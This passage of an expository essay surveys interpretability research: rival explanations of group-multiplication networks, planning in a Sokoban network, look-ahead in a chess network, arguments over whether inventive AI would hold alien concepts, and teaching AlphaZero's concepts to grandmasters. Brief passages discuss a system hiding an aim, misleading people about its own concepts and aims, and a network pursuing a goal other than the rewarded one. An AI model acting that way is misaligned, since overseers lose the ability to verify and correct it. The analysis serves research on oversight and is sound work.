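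*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and found the matrix multiplication only in the simplest case, tracking whether a shuffle is odd or even. The paper argued that the network sorts shuffles into classes called cosets, for example by where a particular card ends up.

Suppose one unit checks whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5. This happens only if the first shuffle puts that card in the position that the second shuffle moves to position 5. The unit gives the first shuffle a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on where it sends the card. It gives the second shuffle the opposite of the value for the position that shuffle moves to position 5. The two values cancel exactly when the positions match. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together their results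 identify the combined shuffle.

The units in these networks output zero for any negative sum, so on this account each one misses about half of the mismatches, and other units have to detect them. If the units output the absolute value instead, each would detect every mismatch, and the network should improve without further training. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrices fitted cosets equally well. For example, the scores that the matrix account predicts are correlated with the number of cosets two shuffles share.

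Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each team had found a real pattern but not the whole algorithm. Each shuffle's matrix moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space onto one another, just as the shuffle moves the cards. Each unit works with a pair of these points, so its numbers come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The numbers are also the same for all shuffles that move a point to the same place, which produces the cosets.

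The new account also explains why networks had learned one representation with 4×4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs only five points, and so 5² = 25 units, while the other needs ten points and 10² = 100 units.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to use them to prove minimum levels of accuracy for 100 networks. With their own account, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but could prove no minimum for about half. With the coset account, they could prove no minimum for any network, although they acknowledge that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the new account, for instance by leaving out some pairs of points. All 100 networks showed both of the earlier patterns, so people could not tell from those patterns alone which networks they understood.

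### Telling rival explanations apart

These networks have only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers could test them all. Two careful teams still reached conflicting conclusions, both supported by interventions. Removing a part of a network shows that the part is needed, but this could not settle the disagreement because both teams were largely describing the same parts. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results still appeared to support that account. They concluded that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it.

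Interventions are more informative when two explanations predict different results, as with the absolute-value change and the pizza algorithm's dependence on the distance between its inputs. But someone has to think of the rival explanation first, and here the unified account came 20 months after the matrix account.

The clock and the pizza both work for addition, but they fail differently. With only one circle left, the pizza network gets every sum wrong at certain distances between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on the distance. So anyone predicting the mistakes of a damaged or simplified network would need to know which method it uses. An account that fits only half the networks is also of little help in ruling out a hidden aim in the other half.

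### Planning in Sokoban

Planning is closer to inventing something than adding numbers is, because it involves comparing possible steps and rejecting some of them. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of the rules. They guessed that a plan would record, for each square, whether the network would push a box off it and in which direction. They trained probes on 3,000 games to predict this from the activations. A probe that read the activations for a single square did far better than one that read the puzzle itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.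 The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed when the way was blocked. Making the network wait for five moves before acting improved its plans.

To test whether the network was using these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make it take the long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the network walked the long way and solved the level in 98.8% of cases. In levels where the aim was to make it push a box the long way, it did so in 80.6% of cases. With random patterns of similar strength, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

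In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how the weights of a similar network build the plan. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the maze. They found that individual channels store moves directly. A high value in a "right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right. They identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. Erasing these channels between moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

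The network builds its plan in small steps. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by marking the first squares of possible routes. Others extend each route one square at a time, more strongly in a straight line than around a corner. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the weights between competing channels, both routes stayed active. When they forced the values at a wall to be positive, the planned route went through the wall.

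The network was trained on levels of 10×10 squares. The researchers also used their explanation to get it to solve a 40×40 level, by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times stronger and using a probe to read off its moves.

The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter one connects first, not because its plan represents length. This would have been hard to discover by watching the network play, because training penalised every move and an observer would probably conclude that the network compares lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. The mechanism is a harmless example of a network learning something other than the goal that training rewarded.

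The explanation is still incomplete. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four more networks, but they could not label 21 of the 96 channels.

### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers trained the networks described so far, or close copies of them, mainly to study them, but Leela Chess Zero's developers built it to win at chess. The full program combines a network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the 109-million-parameter network looks ahead within a single pass.

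They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the stronger network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then ran the stronger network on the original position but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position.

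If the network looks ahead, its choice of current move should depend on the square where the player's *next* move will land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activations on that square in one of the later layers had a large effect, equivalent to reducing the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Among squares without an obvious role, even the most important had less than a third of that effect on average, measured in log odds. One attention head often carries information from this future square back to the square of the current move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of about 1.5 million attention values to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. In positions with one clearly best continuation, a probe could predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

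This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. It does not explain how the network finds those moves, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's first move.

### From these networks to inventive ones

Some of these algorithms may be small inventions. Zhong and colleagues describe the pizza algorithm as previously unknown, and Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier version of the matrix algorithm they found. The networks were trained only on worked examples, so they had no text to copy a method from. If these algorithms are new, people have already learned new algorithms by studying a network's internals.

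The researchers could recognise these algorithms in the weights because they already knew the trigonometry, group theory and standard search methods that the algorithms used. An inventive system might use mathematics that nobody has developed yet. Even within modular arithmetic, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that exact analysis is harder for operations other than addition, because some of them have no known analytical algorithm. The successes are also a biased sample, since algorithms that nobody recognises tend to be classed as "other", as the non-circular networks were.

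The explanations also become less complete as the networks get larger. The modular addition network has a little over 200,000 weights, and researchers could write its algorithm as a formula. In the Sokoban network, they explained the main mechanisms but not every channel. In the chess network, they showed that certain information matters and traced part of its path. Harder tasks probably account for some of this decline, but these results don't suggest that the same methods would fully explain a system with billions of weights.

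These analyses also took a lot of skilled work. Nanda and colleagues mention "significant amounts of manual effort". Stander and colleagues found their project difficult even though they had a small network, access to every possible input and a well-understood mathematical task.

AI agents may remove much of this last obstacle. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 84 circuits in small, partly artificial transformers. One circuit computes how often a certain symbol has appeared so far. The agents produced useful explanations, though no underlying model was consistently the best. The benchmark gives them each circuit's location, which makes the task easier. It also avoids famous circuits, where an agent might remember the published answer. This precaution is sensible because a truly new algorithm would have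 no published answer.

Using agents for interpretability work does not necessarily lead to better use of a network's internals. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers found that current tools for reading activations gave interpretability agents no clear advantage. Agents could still help a great deal by proposing many rival explanations of the same network and looking for interventions that would distinguish between them. People were slowest at this work in the dispute over card shuffles.

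## The argument that an inventive system's concepts would be beyond us

If an inventive system uses concepts that nobody has, people might be unable to understand it however good their tools are. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, made a version of this argument in 2023. It has four premises:

1. A system that goes beyond human knowledge gains structure that people lack. "Structure" includes ideas, skills and ways of thinking.
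2. That structure is central to what the system does.
3. People cannot acquire it well enough to follow the system's thinking.
4. New structure changes what the older parts do, so what people had already understood about them goes out of date.

The first premise is close to a truism, since the appeal of an inventive system is that it could discover things people haven't. But a new solution need not involve new concepts. For example, FunSearch's record-setting cap set came from a program made of familiar operations.

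Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of knowledge. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a system that knows about an obscure species of grass. Nobody could follow every detail of its thoughts about the grass, but this would hardly matter for predicting what the system does. A new way of doing mathematics would matter much more, because it could affect all of the system's mathematical work, including how it comes up with further ideas.

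To illustrate the third premise, Benson-Tilsen imagines overhearing set theorists talk about "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". An outsider can tell that they are reasoning, because they discuss objects and give proofs. But the outsider can't work out what follows from a result or check whether a step is valid, since it may rest on unstated premises. People usually understand one another by drawing on their own version of the same concept, as when someone mentions a coffee cup, but the outsider has no concept of an HOD mouse to draw on.

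For the fourth premise, Benson-Tilsen compares a growing mind to the philosopher Otto Neurath's ship, whose crew has to rebuild it at sea. In software, for example, if programmers replace a function, every program that calls it may behave differently, even though nobody has edited those programs. Similarly, someone who correctly understands how a system uses a concept today might be wrong next month, because the system has since connected that concept to a new one.

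### Gaps that observers might not notice

People who lack a concept may not realise they are missing anything. Suppose the set theorists develop a powerful way of thinking that would also work in many other fields. It would first appear in their results about sets, which the outsider can't read, so the outsider would see no sign of it.

A system might also handle the same subject in several separate parts. Someone who had studied two of them could easily think they knew how the system handles that subject, even though a third part handles it differently.

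A tool's assumptions can also hide gaps in researchers' understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that the network combines features by addition and that only a few are active at once. If the network stored a new concept in some other form, the autoencoder might miss it or split it into misleading pieces.

A plausible but wrong interpretation is probably worse than an obvious gap in understanding, because it gives people no reason to keep looking. A comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a real example. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, which was plausible but wrong, because the island was sometimes imaginary.

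### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the set of concepts a machine uses, *C*ₘ, with the set of concepts people understand, *C*ₕ. The two sets overlap, and people can use the shared concepts to communicate with the machine. People lack the other concepts in *C*ₘ, but only some of these are alien concepts, which matter to the machine's behaviour and which people could not grasp even with help.

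A concept can therefore be new to people without being alien, as the pizza method of adding numbers seems to have been. Premises 1 and 2 imply only that there will be important concepts outside *C*ₕ. The argument needs premise 3 to conclude that any of them are alien.

Explanatory optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are absent or don't matter much. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, and the weak version that they can understand most of it. Both apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", a limit on how complex the system's knowledge can be. Both assume people can use memory aids, other tools and as much time as they need.

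Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for either version. They present the idea as a conjecture that interpretability research depends on, and invite others to make it precise and then prove or refute it.

The idea comes largely from the physicist David Deutsch, who modelled explanation on computation. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Similarly, some minds might be universal explainers, able to understand any other mind in the same class. Nobody has yet defined this class, which makes the strong version hard to refute. If people failed to understand a system, defenders of the strong version could always say that the system belonged to a higher class.

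The weak version would be enough for a lot of useful research, but not enough to rule out a hidden aim, which could be in the part people don't understand.

Explanatory optimism might be true in two ways. Machines and people might end up with the same concepts, which would undermine premises 1 and 2. Or their concepts might differ, but people could learn the machines' concepts from a good explanation, which would undermine premise 3.

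### Evidence that networks converge

The best-known case for shared concepts is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which further narrows the range of representations they might learn.

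Huh and colleagues tested the idea on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those ten pictures. The more capable language models agreed more with the vision models, but the average share that matched reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

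Later tests suggest that the agreement is real but limited. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some common measures of similarity favour large networks. Wider networks can score higher even when their representations are unrelated, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks. The paper corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. This removed most of the convergence in overall layout. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

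In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues (2026) found more agreement on the overall layout. For each model, they connected all the items with links of the shortest possible total length, then compared which items were directly linked. Agreement on the links remained after the same correction and generally rose with model size. It was much weaker when they also required the links to have similar lengths.

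The most damaging test is *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). The original experiment used only 1,024 pictures, so a picture of a car may have had few other cars to match with. Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the fall. In a large collection, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches it with other captions about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

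The trend towards more agreement may also be ending. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. Recent models agreed with vision models less than the earlier trend would predict, given their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by how well models predict ordinary text.

Convergence also depends on the data. In tests from 2025 that Koepke and colleagues review, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that agreement varies with how much information the two kinds of data share, and Hadgi and colleagues found weaker agreement for models that had learned only from three-dimensional shapes. By contrast, Koepke and colleagues compared six language models and found that they ranked similarities within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A system that has learned mostly from human writing is therefore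 more likely to share people's concepts than one that has learned from simulated games or raw measurements.

Even strong agreement would not prove that the models represent the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough and that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. For example, two models might both place pictures of cows close together, one because it detects the cows and the other because it detects the grass.

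This is fairly good evidence that capable networks learn many familiar categories, but much weaker evidence about the concepts behind an invention, because the tests used ordinary pictures and captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that systems built for a special purpose may not converge, since they may do better with shortcuts or representations "detached from reality". They also note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could by itself produce some of the convergence.

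Convergence could even support the pessimistic argument. In the original study, the most capable vision models resembled one another, while the weaker ones varied. If some subject has a best representation and machines reach it before people do, they might all share concepts that people lack.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason people and machines might share concepts. According to *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information. A gas contains a vast number of moving molecules, but its temperature and a few other quantities are enough for most predictions about its effects elsewhere. Wentworth suggests that human concepts are typically summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones.

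Advanced AI systems would most plausibly share our everyday concepts. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, so more advanced systems would have no reason to abandon those features. It considers theoretical concepts much more likely to become alien, because people have replaced their theories of fundamental physics many times since ancient Greece, but not their concept of a dog. The essay also discusses specialised concepts, which people invent for a particular purpose. Nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn without the game of chess, and an advanced system might invent many such concepts for activities that people have never thought of.

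Inventions in mathematics and science mostly belong to the last two categories, where the hypothesis is least reassuring. Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are distinct enough for two minds that both have a concept of snow to mean the same thing by it. He doesn't claim that every mind uses every natural abstraction. In the discussion under the 2021 post, he gives the example of people on a tropical island who never see snow and so never use the concept. A commenter points out that people might still lack some equally natural idea, as some ancient cultures lacked the concept of zero. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with premise 1, although it suggests that the missing concepts would have clear boundaries.

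Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two separate portions of a gas. A concept Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

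Temperature approximately meets both. Anyone can find it by measuring either portion, and once they know it, learning the detailed state of one portion gives them almost no further information about the other.

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has concepts that satisfy mediation. If the first agent's concept is a natural latent, the second agent's concepts are enough to work out its value, because they must contain all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share, and a natural latent contains only shared information. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no other kind of concept has this guarantee.

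The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. The two answers nearly always match, so "which side comes up more often" is almost redundant. The theorem implies that someone who thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias can work out the answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

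This guarantee depends on conditions that are demanding for an inventive system. People and the machine have to make the same predictions, but the machine may be useful because it makes better ones. Natural latents also don't always exist. And the theorem doesn't limit how hard the translation can be. The second agent's "concept" could be a complete record of *X*₁, which satisfies mediation but involves no understanding. The theorem would then guarantee only that someone could calculate the machine's concept from raw data, perhaps by a method that nobody could follow.

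Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, had earlier criticised the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. The theorem advances the mathematics, but it doesn't show that the concepts in an actual inventive system are natural latents.

### Learning the concepts we lack

Premise 3 looks weaker if people have time to study. A student can join the conversation of the set theorists in Benson-Tilsen's example after some years of training, and most people now learn about zero as children. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 and tries to explain electronics. The audience would probably be baffled because they lacked the intermediate concepts and the years of teaching. But they were able to learn, since their brains were much like those of today's physics students.

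These examples show only that someone without the right background can't follow a conversation as it happens. People could learn every concept involved.

Benson-Tilsen could reply that all of these concepts came from human minds. A student who learns set theory can use the same habits of thought as the teacher, while a machine's concepts may depend on habits that no person has. This worry is reasonable, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that in extreme cases it could be strictly impossible to understand a machine through one's own version of its ideas. However, the pizza method is a concept that came from a network and is still easy to explain. There is also some evidence that chess grandmasters can learn concepts from a chess program.

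Deutsch's analogy supports the view that people could in principle learn an inventive system's concepts, but simulating a system is different from understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could carry out a network's calculations by hand. For a network with 100 billion weights, each token would take about 200 billion additions and multiplications, or more than 6,000 years at one per second. The person would then have the token but would not know why the network produced it.

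Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations to be fairly short. Their length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. They claim that such explanations exist. Finding one might take an enormous amount of computation, but a person with enough time and memory aids should then be able to understand it.

We have some reason to expect short explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a network can do well on new inputs only if it has found regularities, which make compression possible. But a description could be much shorter than the data and still be too long for anyone to learn. If the best theory of some disease required a million separate facts, nobody could keep the whole theory in mind. This seems the most likely way for a concept to be truly alien.

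Even then, people might understand part of it. Wentworth's example of a natural abstraction is the DNA sequences typical of a kind of tree. The full pattern is too large for a human brain to hold, but people can refer to it, estimate it and reason about what it predicts. That could be enough to use the million-fact theory.

The system could also help by explaining its own concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that relying on these explanations adds another point of failure, because a system could easily mislead people about concepts they don't share. The risk is greatest when the system explains its own aims, because people can't test that explanation by building something with it.

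### Predicting an outcome without following the steps

Premise 4 matters most if people have to understand every step. Benson-Tilsen recognises that sometimes they don't. Someone watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play an amateur can't predict his moves, which may come from new ideas he has during the game, but can be almost certain that he will win. A perfect chess program would win from any winning position, however strange its moves looked.

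A search for an answer that people can check is even simpler. If a program looks for the factors of a large number, anyone can check the result by multiplying them, regardless of how the search worked or how much its methods changed along the way. Even a small checker can test the work of a much more capable system.

These predictions require knowing what the system is trying to do or having a complete test of its output. Kasparov's wins are predictable because he wants to win, and a new idea about chess makes him better at it. But a new idea about what is worth doing might make him stop playing. Benson-Tilsen argues that new structure could change a system's aims as well as its abilities, particularly before its aims have settled.

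The test also has to cover everything that matters. Multiplying proposed factors together is a complete check of whether they are correct, but a load test doesn't check everything that matters about a bridge. Benson-Tilsen adds that a search has nothing else hidden in it only if it is implemented perfectly. For example, a program that returns the correct factors might also do something harmful while it runs.

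Developers can also limit the problem by keeping the weights fixed. An accurate explanation of a fixed network stays accurate, although the network's owners can still connect it to new tools or give it new kinds of input. Premise 4 therefore applies less to AlphaEvolve, where new structure builds up mainly in readable programs, than to TTT-Discover, which changes its weights as it works.

### Never, or not in time

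The pessimistic argument could mean that no human could ever understand an inventive system, or that no human could understand it in time. It supports the second claim fairly well but offers little support for the first.

The claim that people could never understand an inventive system's concepts requires a concept that matters to the system and that people could not learn with any amount of time and help. Benson-Tilsen's argument allows for such concepts, and so does the possibility of theories too large for a brain. But the examples of set theory, zero and Polynesian navigation all involve concepts that people have learned, so they don't show that unlearnable concepts exist. They are also all human concepts, so they can't show that strong explanatory optimism is true either.

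The argument that people could not understand an inventive system's concepts in time requires only a difference in speed. Benson-Tilsen points out that people can develop new ideas only so fast, and that a system that goes far beyond them in a short time would have to be much faster. The system could build each new concept on the last, so people would fall further behind while still learning the first. Even the tiny, unchanging networks in the dispute over card shuffles occupied researchers for 20 months. Automated tools could find explanations much faster, but people would still have to learn them.

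How much the delay matters depends on what people want the explanation for. Mathematicians can spend ten years learning from a machine's proof because the proof will not change. A company that wants to know whether a system has a hidden aim needs the answer before it gives the system important work. If the developers retrain the system every few months, an explanation that takes two years will describe a system that is no longer in use. They could keep one version unchanged until people had caught up, but they would miss whatever a newer version could have invented in the meantime.

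## Extracting a machine's concepts and teaching them to people

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts in a reasonable time comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to recover many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that chess players do not already have and then tried to teach them to four world champions.

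### Finding a concept that nobody has named

Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, but nobody can label examples of an unknown concept. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices instead. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations (sequences of moves by both sides) and chooses one. If its search clearly favours one continuation, that continuation probably differs from the others by having more or less of some feature, which is a candidate concept. For example, it may have more active pieces or fewer threats to AlphaZero's own pieces.

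The researchers represented each candidate concept as a vector, a list with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the vector and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Suppose a layer has three activations, with values of 3, 1 and 5 in the chosen continuation and 1, 1 and 6 in a rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the chosen continuation higher, 3 to 1, so it could represent a concept behind AlphaZero's choice. The vector (0, 0, 1) is ruled out because it scores the rejected continuation higher, 6 to 5.

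An optimisation program searched for a vector that scored the chosen continuation higher than a rejected one at every step. It also minimised the total size of the numbers in the vector, which makes most of them zero. Many vectors would pass a single comparison by luck, so the program used several rejected continuations that branched off at different moves.

Schut and colleagues searched the positions and layers that seemed most likely to reveal new concepts. They selected positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. To choose the layers, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In one of the later layers, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' covered 7,857, a rough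 sign that AlphaZero's games contain something the grandmasters' games don't.

### Filtering the candidates

Many of the candidates were likely to be familiar ideas or to fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The researchers first tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts shown in the study, students improved much more when trained on the concept's own examples than on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of those examples, they played the concept's positions as well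 as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of its ordinary training. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The researchers then tested each remaining vector for novelty by trying to rebuild it from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and separately from the main directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

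The novelty test is indirect because it compares games rather than what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

### Teaching four world champions

The four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title, each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles that exemplified the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

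| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth only slightly. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but their published counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests, especially since the 13 results come from only four people. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept.

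A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, while the student network's training was compared with training on random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned that the puzzles had strange answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level routinely look for unobvious ideas. The third set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but with only four per concept in each set, chance differences could be large. A good control group would be other grandmasters who study equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts, then take the same final test.

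The players' comments suggest that they were learning something. They described ideas as "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one called a puzzle "very complicated". In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop elsewhere, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour looks pointless, but it weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. If Black's pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four after studying.

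Nobody can say exactly what this concept is. Schut and colleagues suggest that it involves using the opponent's weaknesses to pursue long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that what its puzzles have in common may not be clear. The players could use the concept without a definition, much as people learn to recognise a composer's style, and this may be enough for someone who wants to play better chess.

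Someone who wants to predict AlphaZero's moves would also need to know when a concept doesn't apply. The study could not test this, because every puzzle in the final phase was an example of one of the concepts. A player who started making AlphaZero-like detours everywhere might have done well on the test and badly in real games.

### What the filters leave unknown

The study shows at most that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are teachable. It can't show what share of them are, because before showing any candidates to people, the researchers discarded those that failed a teachability test. If AlphaZero had alien concepts, this filter would probably have removed many of them.

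The discarded candidates weren't necessarily unteachable, though. Some probably fitted only one position, and others may have failed because every earlier version of AlphaZero that played well in general already had the concept. The student was also a poor stand-in for a person. It had the same design as its teacher, so it might easily learn a pattern that no person could follow. It had to learn entirely from examples, whereas a person might understand some of the discarded concepts after a short explanation. Researchers could test this by also trying to teach grandmasters a random sample of the discarded concepts.

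The search could find only concepts that the network stores as a direction in its activations, and it looked for a single concept behind each plan. The result is also limited because the students were world champions, who were probably the people best placed to learn these ideas. Weaker players might need a different kind of teaching.

A later study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the least familiar concepts may be in a network's deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. It examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues interpret the fall as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers may also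 have discarded information the network no longer needed, or stored it in a form that was harder to read. Low accuracy on human concepts doesn't show that people couldn't learn whatever replaced them.

### Findings from scientific models

Researchers have begun to look for discoveries inside models trained on scientific data, where a new idea could be much more valuable than one in chess. Successes are still rare. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) count the AlphaZero study among the cases where interpretability led to a tested practical result, but note that such cases are a small fraction of the literature.

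One of the clearest scientific examples concerns Alzheimer's disease. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights trained on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes are active. Its researchers then used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked out what the model was relying on.

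Goodfire first trained probes, which showed that the model's last layer represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which of the two mattered for the diagnosis, the company then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the model's success at detecting Alzheimer's, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to the disease.

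Cancer researchers already used fragment length for early detection, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's. The model helped by picking out this familiar property from a huge number of possible signals. Someone might have tried it anyway because of the cancer research, but the analysis gave a reason to try it before other signals.

Goodfire then tested the idea without the model. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. It kept the 11 most consistently useful and combined them in a simple weighted formula. Goodfire fitted the formula to data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

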